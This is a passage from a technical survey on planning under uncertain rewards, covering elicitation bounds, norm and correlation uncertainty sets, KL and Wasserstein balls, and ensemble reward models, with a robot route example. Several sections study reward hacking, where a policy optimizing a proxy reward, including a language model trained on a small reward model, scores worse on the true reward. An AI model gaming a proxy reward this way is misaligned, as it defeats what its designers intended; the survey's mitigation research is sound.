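The first line forces v(s) to be at least the best return obtainable from s, so the second line keeps the best overall return within ε of the demonstrator's. A grid with 2,500 states and four actions needs 10,001 inequalities. Because these are jointly linear in w and v, duality gives a single linear program for the max-min policy. Huang and colleagues' approach is still useful when the planner can learn good policies but has no explicit model of the transitions.

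Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a share α of its time on previously unvisited state-action pairs and its declared limit is below α/n, where n is the number of pairs already visited. With n = 50 and α = 0.2, the condition requires a limit below 0.004. The rewards sum to 1 and most are tiny, so this is less strict than it looks. The set can also shrink when the condition is not met.

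Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the largest shortfall that a policy optimal under the true reward could have under any reward in the set. This shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are tight. It can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, if they cover enough different behaviour and each limit is close to the demonstrator's actual shortfall. For example, knowing that a demonstrator is exactly 3 points worse than optimal rules out any reward under which they would be 4 points worse.

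The same paper constructs cases in which two standard likelihood-based methods stay wrong by a fixed amount while the set approaches the right rewards. This is an advantage if the declared limits are correct, as the theory assumes. Even then, the set keeps some useless rewards. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrator, and Kim and colleagues need additional measures to avoid selecting it.

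### Asking for bounds

Regan and Boutilier start with a lower and an upper bound on each reward, then get their inequalities by asking questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" If b is the midpoint of the current interval, each answer halves the interval, so ten answers make it about a thousand times narrower.

When every state-action pair has its own reward, a person could never answer enough questions to determine them all, so the choice of question matters. One rule is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. Another is to multiply each interval's width by how often the current plan, or the opponent's best alternative to it, takes that action in that state, and ask about the reward with the largest product. This avoids questions about states that neither would visit. The questioning can stop once the plan's maximum regret is small enough, even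 if many rewards still have wide intervals.

*Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) extends the approach to rewards that are sums of separate parts, which is close to asking about feature weights. Asking ten questions about each of ten weights takes 100 questions, regardless of the number of states.

Finding a policy with minimax regret is NP-hard, unlike finding the max-min policy. To reduce the work, Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* uses the policies that are optimal for at least one reward in the set. In the route example, both routes are in this group if the set contains lava weights above and below −4.

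### One answer in the route example

Suppose the outer bounds put the lava weight between −10 and 10. The short route's worst case is −14, which is lower than the long route's −8, so the robot takes the long route. If a person then confirms that the weight is at least −3, the short route's worst case rises to −7, so the robot takes the short route.

The answer removes every reward below −3 from the set, whatever the shape of the posterior and however many samples the planner draws. Without it, the lowest of 10,000 samples from the power-law posterior was typically about −29. The comparisons in the earlier sections could not rule out any reward completely, because their likelihood never falls to zero. The answer can do so only because it is treated as certain. If the person gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, the normal posterior still has about 0.025% of its probability below −4, and a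 planner that takes the minimum of 1,000 samples would choose the long route in about 22% of runs.

Asking whether the weight is at least −4 would have been even better, because either answer settles the choice of route. Halving the interval can take longer. For example, if the true weight is −1, the robot asks about 0, −5 and −2.5 before it can take the short route.

### The dual program for a small polytope

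The planner can also obtain the bound of −3 indirectly. Let ℓ be the lava weight and s the weight of a sand cell. A person would rather cross one lava cell than two sand cells, and also says that a sand cell is no worse than 1.5 steps. With an outer bound on ℓ, the set is a triangle:

```
−ℓ + 2s ≤ 0       (comparison)
     −s ≤ 1.5     (direct answer)
      ℓ ≤ 10      (outer bound)
```

Its corners, written as (ℓ, s), are (−3, −1.5), (10, −1.5) and (10, 5). Let q be the probability that the robot takes the short route. It then expects 8 − 4q steps, q lava cells and no sand, so its return is −8 + 4q + qℓ. The dual program has one variable for each inequality:

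```
maximize    −8 + 4q − 1.5 y₂ − 10 y₃
subject to  −y₁ + y₃ = −q        (lava)
            2y₁ − y₂ = 0         (sand)
            y₁, y₂, y₃ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ q ≤ 1
```

A positive y₃ only lowers the objective, so the optimal y₃ is 0. This leaves y₁ = q and y₂ = 2q, and the objective becomes −8 + q. The best choice is q = 1, with a guaranteed return of −7.

Adding y₁ = 1 times the comparison to y₂ = 2 times the direct answer gives −ℓ ≤ 3, the bound on lava that proves the guarantee. These values also measure how much the guarantee depends on each piece of evidence. If the limit for sand were 2 steps instead of 1.5, the guarantee would fall by 2 × 0.5 = 1, to −8, and the routes would tie. The outer bound has y₃ = 0, so the guarantee does not depend on it. A designer can use these numbers to decide which answer to recheck.

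### When the evidence is wrong

People sometimes give wrong answers. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the answers are correct is 36% for 20 answers and 8% for 50. Collecting more answers therefore makes the set smaller but also less likely to contain the true reward. Regan and Boutilier use a tolerance to handle people who say they are not sure, but leave wrong answers to later work.

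An empty set at least signals that something is wrong. Questions that halve an interval never produce this warning. Suppose the true lava weight is −6 and the person wrongly says that it is at least −3. Every later question asks whether the weight is at least some value above −3, and the correct answer is always "no". The interval shrinks toward −3 without a contradiction, and the robot becomes confident in the wrong route. An occasional question about a value outside the current interval would expose the error.

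The usual repair adds a slack variable to each inequality, so that c_i·w ≤ d_i becomes

c_i·w ≤ d_i + s_i, with s_i ≥ 0 and Σ s_i ≤ S.

A linear program finds the smallest total slack S for which the set is not empty, and the designer can allow a bit more. For example, if one person says the lava weight is at least −3 and another says it is at most −5, the smallest total is 2, and the set is all weights from −5 to −3. With a total of 3, the set runs from −6 to −2. The robot takes the long route in both cases.

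Slack handles small inaccuracies better than completely wrong answers. To allow for wrong answers, the planner can keep every weight vector that satisfies all but a few of the inequalities. Allowing up to two errors in 20 answers raises the chance that the set contains the true reward from 36% to 92%. The set becomes a union of 190 overlapping polytopes, one for each pair of answers that might be wrong, and the planner has to guard against the worst reward in any of them.

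The constraints need some tolerance even when the expert is perfect, because the planner estimates μ_E from a limited number of trajectories. In Syed and Schapire's analysis, the number of trajectories needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but it quadruples each time the designer halves the allowed error.

S, the number of errors and ε all determine the size of the set, so the designer chooses a level of caution by setting them. The plan can be very sensitive to this choice. If an optimal expert takes the short route, then w ≥ −4 and the robot can take the short route too. If the expert might be 0.1 worse than optimal, the bound becomes −4.1 and the robot takes the long route. An answer of "at least −3" is more robust, because the plan stays the same even if the answer is wrong by up to 1.

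### What the evidence leaves open

A feature that never appears in the evidence has a coefficient of zero in every inequality, so only the outer bounds limit its weight. In Huang and colleagues' grid experiment, the demonstration contained no information about the fifth terrain, and the planner avoided that terrain because the bounds allowed it to be bad. In the route example without any answers, the robot takes the long way if the outer bound is −10 and crosses the lava if it is −3.5. The designer still has to guess how bad an unseen feature could be, but expresses that guess in the outer bounds instead of the tail of the prior.

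As with posterior samples, every reward in the set counts equally, however improbable, so Brown and colleagues expect methods like LPAL and the one by Huang and colleagues to be overly conservative. The problem grows with the number of features, because the opponent can set every weight to its worst value at once. Suppose a plan encounters each of 12 unknown features once, and every weight lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case return is −12. If the weights were independent and uniformly distributed over that range, the return would have a standard deviation of 2, and the probability of a return below −11 would be about 5 in 10 trillion.

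Lazzati and Metelli represent the set by its centroid instead of its worst point. This avoids the extreme corners, but a planner that maximizes return under the centroid is again planning with a mean. A planner can keep the worst case and still avoid the corners by asking about the weights that its dual program shows to be most important, or by limiting how far all the weights together may move from an estimate.

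## Rewards near the proxy: norm balls and correlation sets

A planner with no posterior and no inequalities can still limit how far the weights move together. It needs one estimated reward, which may be the proxy, and a rule for how far the true reward can be from it. The most common rule sets a maximum distance, the radius ρ, which makes the uncertainty set a ball around the estimate. Liu and colleagues suggest such a ball for their general utilities and assume that the designer knows the radius.

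### The worst case in a norm ball

Let R̂ be the estimated reward, with one number for each state-action pair, and let x be the vector of a policy's visit frequencies x(s,a) from the linear program. The policy's estimated return is R̂·x. The opponent changes the reward by δ, whose ℓp norm, ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ(s,a)|^p)^(1/p), can't exceed ρ.

By Hölder's inequality, δ·x is never below −‖δ‖_p ‖x‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for every x some δ reaches this limit. Therefore

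min over δ of (R̂ + δ)·x = R̂·x − ρ‖x‖_q.

The norm ‖x‖_q is called the dual norm. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, derive this formula along with the reward that attains it:

R(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − ρ (x(s,a)/‖x‖_q)^(q−1).

The three usual norms give the opponent quite different options:

| Ball | Dual norm of the visits | What the opponent does |
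|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: the changes sum to at most ρ | Largest single entry | Takes ρ from the most visited pair |
| ℓ2: the squared changes sum to at most ρ² | Root of the sum of squares | Lowers each reward in proportion to its visits |
| ℓ∞: each reward changes by at most ρ | Total visits | Lowers every reward by ρ |

In a discounted problem that never ends, total discounted visits are 1/(1 − γ) under every policy. An ℓ∞ ball around the proxy therefore lowers every policy's worst-case return by the same amount, so it doesn't change the plan, however large the ball is.

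The ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls favour policies that spread their visits. Suppose there is one state with two actions, with estimated rewards of 1 and 0 per step. With an ℓ2 ball of radius 2, the max-min planner takes the second action 31% of the time. The ball treats both rewards as equally uncertain, even if nobody has ever tried the second action, so hedging meant as caution can lead the planner to try the actions about which least is known.

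### The route example at radius 4

The same problem appears in the route example if the ball covers the reward of every step on the map. Each route visits each of its state-action pairs once, so under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls the short route's worst case is −4 − ρ, −4 − 2ρ and −4 − 4ρ, and the long route's is −8 − ρ, −8 − 2.83ρ and −8 − 8ρ. A robot that must commit to one route therefore takes the short one at every radius. If it can randomize, it mixes the routes at large radii under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls, but it still takes the short one at least half the time. The lava cell's reward is no more uncertain than any other cell's, so the ball gives the robot no reason to avoid the lava.

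A ball on the lava weight alone works as intended. Its centre is 0 and all the norms are the same in one dimension, so the lowest weight in the set is −ρ. The robot therefore switches to the long route once the radius ρ exceeds 4. In the earlier sections, a lava weight of −4 was two standard deviations below the posterior mean. Without a posterior, there is no way to judge whether a radius of 4 is large or small.

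If several weights are uncertain, the relative scales of their uncertainty matter as much as the radius. If the step weight can vary by up to ρ and the lava weight by up to 10ρ, the worst cases are −4 − 14ρ for the short route and −8 − 8ρ for the long one, so the robot switches to the long route at ρ = 2/3. If the lava weight can vary by only 4ρ, the robot never switches. Gadot and colleagues' formula extends to weighted norms, so a designer can set these scales. Scaling an ℓ2 ball by a posterior covariance matrix gives the same ellipsoid as a credible region.

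### Reward sets as penalties

The ball turned the worst case into a penalty on the policy, and any other set around an estimate does the same. If D is the set of allowed changes, the worst-case return is R̂·x − Ω(x), where

Ω(x) = max over δ in D of −δ·x.

Reinforcement learning researchers already add penalties or bonuses to the return, a practice called regularization. For example, an entropy bonus rewards random behaviour so that the learner keeps exploring, and a KL penalty keeps a policy close to a reference policy.

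*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that worst-case planning and regularization solve the same problem when the set limits changes to the proxy reward separately in each state. If the changes in state s form an ℓ2 ball of radius α, the penalty there is α‖π_s‖, where π_s is the vector of action probabilities.

The penalty saves a lot of computation. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid with balls around both the rewards and the transition probabilities, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds when the algorithm solved for the worst case at every update. Full planning took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and at least 98 seconds without it. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to learning from experience without a model of the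 environment.

Derman, Geist and Mannor also derive reward sets from familiar penalties. For the entropy bonus, they get a set in which the reward for action a is at least ln(1/π(a|s)) above the estimate. This set depends on the policy, so it changes whenever the planner considers a different one. It also contains no reward below the estimate, so it's hard to see as a list of things that might go wrong.

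### The set behind a KL penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive a set for the KL penalty that does not depend on the policy. In each state, the penalty is KL/β, where

KL = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

measures how far the policy π is from the reference policy π₀. A smaller β means a stronger penalty. Let Δ(a) be the amount that the opponent subtracts from the reward for action a. The set allows every Δ with

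Σ_a π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1.

To see that this set gives the KL penalty, write the expected loss as

Σ π(a)Δ(a) = KL/β + (1/β) Σ π(a) ln( π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) / π(a) ).

By Jensen's inequality, the last sum is at most the logarithm of Σ π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)), and this logarithm is at most 0. The loss is therefore at most KL/β, and it equals KL/β when Δ(a) = (1/β) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). So the policy's return is at least its penalized return under every reward in the set.

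Under this constraint, an opponent that lowers the reward for one action has to raise the reward for another action in the same state. Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a grid world with +5 for picking up a pill and −1 for stepping in water. In the state next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises the rewards for moving up or down toward the water.

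In the route example, suppose the choice of route is a single step, the reference policy tosses a fair coin, and β = 1. The penalized robot then takes the short route 98.2% of the time. The opponent lowers the short route's return by 0.675 and raises the long route's by 3.325, which makes both worth −4.675. The penalty therefore mostly protects against the long route being better than it looks, but the designer was worried that lava might be terrible.

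A stronger penalty doesn't fix this. The set never contains a lava weight below −ln 2/β, so it includes weights near −4 only once β falls to about 0.17. At that value, the robot still takes the short route two times out of three. As β goes to 0, the robot copies the reference policy, which chooses the route by coin toss. A KL penalty therefore makes the robot careful only if the reference policy is already careful.

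### Penalties chosen for other reasons

A designer who has a plausible set of rewards can use the equivalence to plan with it using little computation. But if a penalty was chosen for some other reason, the set it corresponds to may not be plausible.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove that the best policy for any concave objective over the visit frequencies (with a mild continuity condition) is also optimal for some adversarial reward. They note that this holds even if the objective was "motivated for separate purposes". For example, it holds for imitation learning, where the objective is to match an expert's visits and there is no reward to begin with. So the existence of an adversarial reward is not evidence that the designer should worry about that reward.

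The implied set isn't unique either. Brekelmans and colleagues explain that an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the uniform policy give the same best policy but different sets. To claim that a penalty protects against a particular mistake in the reward, a designer has to write out the set and check that the mistake is in it. In the route example, the designer would check whether the set includes a lava weight of −10 with the long route still worth −8.

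### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

A correlation set defines closeness to the proxy by how well a reward agrees with it on familiar behaviour, which comes from a reference policy, such as one trained to copy humans. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define a proxy as r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. They call it reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the reference policy's.

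Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst reward with that correlation. Let E_ref be the average over the reference policy's visits, and let P be the proxy, shifted and scaled so that E_ref[P] = 0 and E_ref[P²] = 1. The set contains every reward R with

E_ref[R] = 0,  E_ref[R²] = 1,  E_ref[R·P] = r.

Fixing the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1 is harmless, because any other fixed values would give the same plan.

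The researchers find the worst case with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Every reward in the set has the form

R = rP + √(1 − r²) U,

where U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The opponent controls only U. Let L(s,a) be the planner's share of visits to a pair divided by the reference policy's share. The planner's average reward is then E_ref[L·R], and its average proxy reward is p = E_ref[L·P]. Since U is uncorrelated with both P and any constant, the opponent can exploit only what remains of L after removing those parts, L − 1 − pP. Its mean square is χ² − p², where

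χ² = E_ref[(L − 1)²]

is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits. The opponent's best choice is a U that points in exactly the opposite direction, which gives

worst case = r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

The planner thus maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty for visiting different states from the reference policy. The worst-case reward is low in states the planner visits more often than the reference policy does, by more than the proxy would explain. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, ORPO, subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return, so it also penalizes the part of the change in visits that follows the proxy.

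The set contains only rewards whose correlation with the proxy is exactly r, so it excludes the proxy itself unless r = 1. Adding all the rewards with correlations above r would not change the worst case for any policy with a positive p, because a higher correlation gives such a policy a better worst case. For these policies, r is in effect the lowest correlation allowed.

For the reference policy itself, L is 1 everywhere and the worst case is 0. A policy with a positive worst case therefore beats the reference policy under every reward in the set. This happens when

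p/√χ² > √(1 − r²).

The left-hand side is the correlation between L and the proxy, which measures how closely the planner's changes follow the proxy. It must exceed 0.44 when r = 0.9 and 0.95 when r = 0.3. With a weak proxy, hardly any change to the reference policy's behaviour is guaranteed to be an improvement.

The route example needs a third route here, because with only two, every reward correlates perfectly with the proxy, positively or negatively. Suppose the reference policy takes the short route on 10% of trips, the long route on 80%, and a 12-step route without lava on the other 10%. Each trip counts as one time step, with a proxy reward of −4, −8 or −12, respectively. If r is above about 0.745, the max-min robot always takes the short route. At any lower positive r, it takes the short route on 20% of trips and the long route on 80%, so it only moves the 12-step trips to the short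 route.

At the switching point, the worst reward, when given the proxy's mean and standard deviation, makes both routes worth −7.4. For the short route, this corresponds to a lava weight of −3.4. But the designer knows that the long route's eight steps are worth exactly −8. A correlation set can't encode this kind of knowledge about individual features.

### States the reference policy never visits

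All three conditions on R constrain averages over the reference policy's visits. If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, the reward there doesn't affect the mean, variance or correlation, so the opponent can make that reward arbitrarily low. This matches the formula, where χ² divides by the reference policy's share of visits and becomes infinite when that share is 0.

A max-min planner therefore never visits a state that the reference policy never visits. If the reference policy in the route example has never crossed lava, the robot takes a lava-free route whatever the value of r. The lava weight was also undetermined with posterior samples, but there the prior made very low values improbable, while here nothing limits how bad an unvisited state might be.

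The planner has to estimate L in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng train a neural network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' visits apart, and derive the ratio from its output. If the network is trained too little, unfamiliar states look familiar and the penalty is too small. They found this problem in the original ORPO. In a traffic simulation, training the discriminator more cut the share of ORPO's visits that went to unseen pairs from 0.038% to 0.018%. With their own max-min method, the share was 0.

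### Limiting the set to linear rewards

With no limits on the reward in unvisited states, the set includes many implausible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore offer a second version, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. The weights must satisfy the same three conditions. A linear reward also ties unvisited states to visited ones, because the same weights apply in both. For example, a weight on headway (the gap between vehicles) that fits the states the reference policy visits also applies in the states it doesn't.

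The opponent now solves a small quadratic program over the weights. To get a closed form, the researchers transform the features so that each has an average square of 1 and each pair has an average product of 0, and they require the weights on the transformed features to be non-negative. This generally differs from requiring non-negative weights on the original features, because the transformation mixes the original features.

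The transformation works only if the reference policy's visits vary in every feature. If none of the visited states contains lava, the matrix the planner must invert has a row of zeros, and the data again provide no information about the lava weight. The amount of computation also grows with the cube of the number of features.

### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested both versions in five environments with known true rewards:

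- **Traffic:** the proxy rewards vehicle speed, while the true reward uses commute time. Both also include acceleration and headway.
- **Pandemic:** the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- **Glucose:** the proxy is the patient's expected cost, while the true reward is a measure of blood glucose.
- **Tomato:** the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler to the reward for watered tomatoes.
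- **Language model:** the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion serves as the true reward.

The table gives the average true reward and then the worst case, both in standard deviations above or below the reference policy. The worst cases exclude trajectories that reach unseen state-action pairs. "ORPO+" is ORPO with the longer discriminator training.

| Environment | r | ORPO | ORPO+ | Max-min | Linear max-min |
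|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 / −19,600 | 10.3 / −13,500 | 12.7 / −268 | 16.5 / −11,900 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 / −5,310,000 | 1.2 / −4,460,000 | 1.3 / −63 | 3.7 / −682,000 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 / −27.5 | 6,300 / −8.8 | 6,300 / −1.7 | not tested |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 / −1.5 | 4.0 / −1.1 | 4.6 / −1.4 | not tested |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 / −1.8 | not tested | 5.4 / −0.1 | not tested |

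Max-min had the best worst case in every environment except Tomato. In Tomato, ORPO+ did better on the states the reference policy had visited, but it visited unseen pairs about three times as often as max-min. When those pairs are included, max-min has the better worst case only if their reward could be below about −13,500 standard deviations.

The results on the true reward are mixed. In Pandemic, ORPO scored below the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and both max-min versions avoided this. In Traffic, Tomato and the language model task, ORPO earned more than max-min. The comparison somewhat favors ORPO, because the researchers chose r for max-min by its worst case but tuned ORPO on the true reward, which a designer could not observe.

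All the worst cases in the table are negative, but keeping the reference policy would have guaranteed 0. Training therefore did not find the max-min policy, and it fell far short in Traffic and Pandemic. But when the researchers sampled 1,000 linear rewards at each of several correlations in those two environments, the reference policy had the lowest average return at every correlation. Max-min training produced the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

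In the language model task, they also compared their method with an ensemble of reward models. On the original scale, the reference policy's true score was 15.97. The ensemble raised it to 16.12, max-min to 16.32 and ORPO to 16.51.

The linear version did better when its assumptions held. The next table shows the worst case over linear rewards, first with the proxy's features and then with the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training.

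| Method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO+ | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear max-min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

When the true reward used the proxy's features, only linear max-min had a positive worst case, so only its policies were sure to beat the reference policy under every reward in the set. It lost this guarantee in both environments when the true reward used other features, because the opponent put its largest weight on a feature missing from training. That weight was 0.91 in Traffic, on commute time, and 0.97 in Pandemic, on political cost.

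The general max-min policies barely changed between the two tests because their training had not assumed any particular features. Linear max-min still had the best worst case in Pandemic with the true features, and in Traffic it was second to general max-min.

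## KL and Wasserstein balls around a distribution of rewards

A norm ball surrounds one estimated reward. A planner with a distribution over rewards, such as a posterior, can instead put a ball around that distribution and plan for the worst distribution inside it. Operations researchers call this distributionally robust optimization. It is useful when the posterior may not be fully reliable, for example because its lower tail comes from a prior chosen for mathematical convenience.

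When a model learns from human preferences, the ball can also surround the distribution of the preference data. The opponent can then change how often each kind of prompt, response or answer occurs, which affects the reward only through what a model learns from the altered data. With a ball around a distribution over rewards, the opponent can directly raise the probability of bad rewards.

A ball of reward distributions acts as an ordinary uncertainty set containing the mean reward of each distribution in the ball. If the weights w follow a distribution Q, a policy's expected return is E_Q[w]·μ, so the opponent's choice of Q affects the return only through its mean. CVaR works the same way, but its opponent can multiply each sample's probability by at most 1/(1 − α). KL and Wasserstein balls instead limit the KL divergence or Wasserstein distance between Q and the original distribution.

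### Two ways to measure the distance

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_z Q(z) ln( Q(z)/P(z) ),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of how much more probable Q makes each outcome. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. If Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out, the divergence is infinite.

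The Wasserstein distance is the cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability around. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Let d(R, R′) be the distance between two rewards, and let γ be a joint distribution in which R follows Q and R′ follows P. Each γ is a plan for moving the probability, and the distance of order q ≥ 1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

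W_q(Q, P) = ( min over γ of E_γ[ d(R, R′)^q ] )^(1/q).

Suppose the lava weight is 0 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1% under P, while each value has probability 50% under Q. The KL divergence of Q from P is 1.61. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is 4.9, because 49% of the probability has to move a distance of 10. If the bad weight were −1,000 instead, the Wasserstein distance would be 490, but the KL divergence would still be 1.61 because it depends only on the probabilities, not on how far apart the rewards are.

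The two also differ when Q allows outcomes that P rules out. If P is certain that the weight is 0 and Q is certain that it is −4, the Wasserstein distance is 4 and the KL divergence is infinite. Zhu and colleagues use a pair like this to explain why Wasserstein distances stay informative when distributions barely overlap. They also stress that someone has to choose d, and that the choice determines which changes count as small.

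### The worst distribution under a KL limit

It is easiest to start with an opponent that may choose any distribution but pays β for each unit of KL divergence. Let r be the return of a fixed policy when the reward comes from P. The penalized value is

min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖P) ).

To find the minimum, define a new distribution by multiplying each probability by exp(−r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1:

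Q\*(r) = P(r) exp(−r/β) / Z,  where Z = E_P[exp(−r/β)].

This operation is called exponential tilting, and it shifts probability toward low returns. For any Q,

ln(Q/P) = ln(Q/Q\*) + ln(Q\*/P) = ln(Q/Q\*) − r/β − ln Z.

Averaging this under Q, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖P) = β KL(Q‖Q\*) − β ln Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is smallest, at 0, when Q = Q\*. The tilted distribution is therefore the worst one, and the penalized value is

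−β ln E_P[exp(−r/β)].

If r is normal with mean m and variance σ², tilting moves the mean to m − σ²/β and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence of the shifted distribution is σ²/(2β²), so the opponent pays σ²/(2β), and the penalized value is

m − σ²/(2β).

A ball sets a fixed limit, KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, instead of a price. The worst distribution is again a tilted one (unless the limit is loose enough for the opponent to reach the lowest possible return), and β is whatever value makes it use up the limit. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) finds this value with a search over a single number, in order to reweight the training losses on parts of a language model's responses. In terms of returns, the worst case over the ball is

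max over β > 0 of ( −β ln E_P[exp(−r/β)] − βρ ).

For a normal return the best β is σ/√(2ρ), and the worst case is

m − σ√(2ρ).

With several uncertain weights and a normal posterior, σ is the standard deviation of the policy's return, √(μᵀΣμ). The ball therefore acts as an ellipsoid of mean weights with radius √(2ρ). This radius does not grow with the number of weights, so adding an irrelevant weight for sand does not change the robot's route, although it did with a joint credible region.

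The radius ρ determines how unlikely an event can be for the opponent to treat it as certain. Putting all the probability on an event that had probability p gives a KL divergence of ln(1/p), so a radius of 2 allows this for any event with a probability of at least 13.5%, and a radius of 3 lowers the threshold to about 5%. By the same reasoning, a ball of radius ln 20, or about 3, contains every reweighting that CVaR allows at the 95% level. For a normal return, the worst case in this ball is 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, which is somewhat harsher than the 2.06 for CVaR.

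### The route example under KL

The lava weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the short route's worst-case value over the ball is −4 − 2√(2ρ). This is below the long route's value of −8 when ρ > 2. In the penalized form, the short route's value is −4 − 2/β, which is below −8 when β < 0.5.

The worst distribution differs between these two switching points. It centres the lava weight on −4 at radius 2 and on −8 at β = 0.5, where the opponent's penalty of 4 brings the value back up.

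Both figures are for a robot that commits to one route. Randomizing does not help it under the ball, because the worst case changes in proportion to the probability q of taking the short route. If the penalty applies to the whole policy's return, it is 2q²/β, so halving q cuts it to a quarter. When β is below 1, the robot then mixes the routes, taking the short one with probability β.

The robot's choice depends heavily on the shape of the posterior, because the opponent can only change the probabilities of weights that are possible under the posterior. The uniform posterior from the earlier comparison includes no lava weight below −3.46, so the robot crosses the lava however large the KL radius is.

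With the power-law posterior, by contrast, the opponent can make the mean weight arbitrarily low inside a KL ball of any positive radius. Moving a small share ε of the probability onto weights below −x lowers the mean by at least εx, but the KL divergence is at most ε ln(1/P(w < −x)), which grows only with the logarithm of x. The opponent can therefore stay inside the ball by taking x large and ε small. As a result, the robot takes the long route at every radius, and E_P[exp(−r/β)] is infinite for every β.

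This is not directly visible when a planner uses a finite list of samples, because no reweighting of the list can push the average below its lowest entry. But with the power-law posterior, the worst case keeps falling as the list grows, much as the plain minimum did. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR or another quantile-based measure when the tail is this heavy.

### Mean, variance penalty and minimum as one formula

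Hahami and colleagues use the penalized value to compare ways of combining an ensemble of reward models. They treat the members' scores for a response as samples from a distribution of its reward, and replace the single score used in training with −β ln E[exp(−r/β)]. For any distribution with a finite value, this can be expanded as

mean − variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when the low scores form the longer tail.

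This formula gives three familiar rules. As β goes to infinity, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing the distribution, and the formula reduces to the mean. As β goes to 0, changes carry no penalty, so the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score and the planner takes the ensemble's minimum. If the scores are normal, every term after the variance is zero, so subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is exact. Choosing among these rules therefore means choosing β and, for the variance rule, also assuming that the scores are normal.

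Their illustration is an ensemble of ten in which eight members give a suspect response a high score and two flag it with a low one. With scores of 10 and 0, which are convenient numbers chosen here, the calculation gives:

| β | Weight on the two low scores | Penalized value | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 7.92 | 7.91 |
| 10 | 40% | 7.05 | 7.11 |
| 5 | 65% | 5.88 | 6.22 |
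| 2 | 97% | 3.17 | 3.56 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 1.61 | −0.89 |

At β = 1 the variance rule gives the response a value below the lowest score that any member gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify this. At β = 2 and 5 the rule gives slightly too high a value, because it ignores the negative third moment. The ensemble is meant to catch responses like this one, which a minority of members flagged.

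The table also shows that the penalized value approaches the minimum slowly. For small β it is roughly the minimum plus β ln(K/m), where K is the number of members and m is the number that share the lowest score. If one member had flagged the response instead of two, the value at β = 1 would be 2.30 instead of 1.61, while the plain minimum would still be 0.

With a small ensemble, though, replacing the expectation in the exact formula with an average over K scores gives an estimate that is too high on average, by Jensen's inequality. The bias grows with σ/β. When β is small, the expectation depends almost entirely on scores so low that a small ensemble rarely contains one.

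For the lava weight at β = 0.5, half of the expectation E[exp(−w/β)] comes from weights below −8, which occur about once in 32,000 draws. The exact penalized value of the weight is −4, but an estimate from 1,000 draws is above −4 in roughly seven runs out of eight, so a robot that uses the estimate is usually less cautious than its β implies. For ensembles of typical size, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as a default, although it also has a large estimation error.

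They also set the coefficient on the opponent's penalty equal to the coefficient on the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. They do this for simplicity and note that the two can differ. With the two tied together, letting the language model move further from its starting point also makes the planner more pessimistic about its reward. That may be sensible, since a model that moves further has more chances to exploit errors, but how pessimistic to be is a separate decision.

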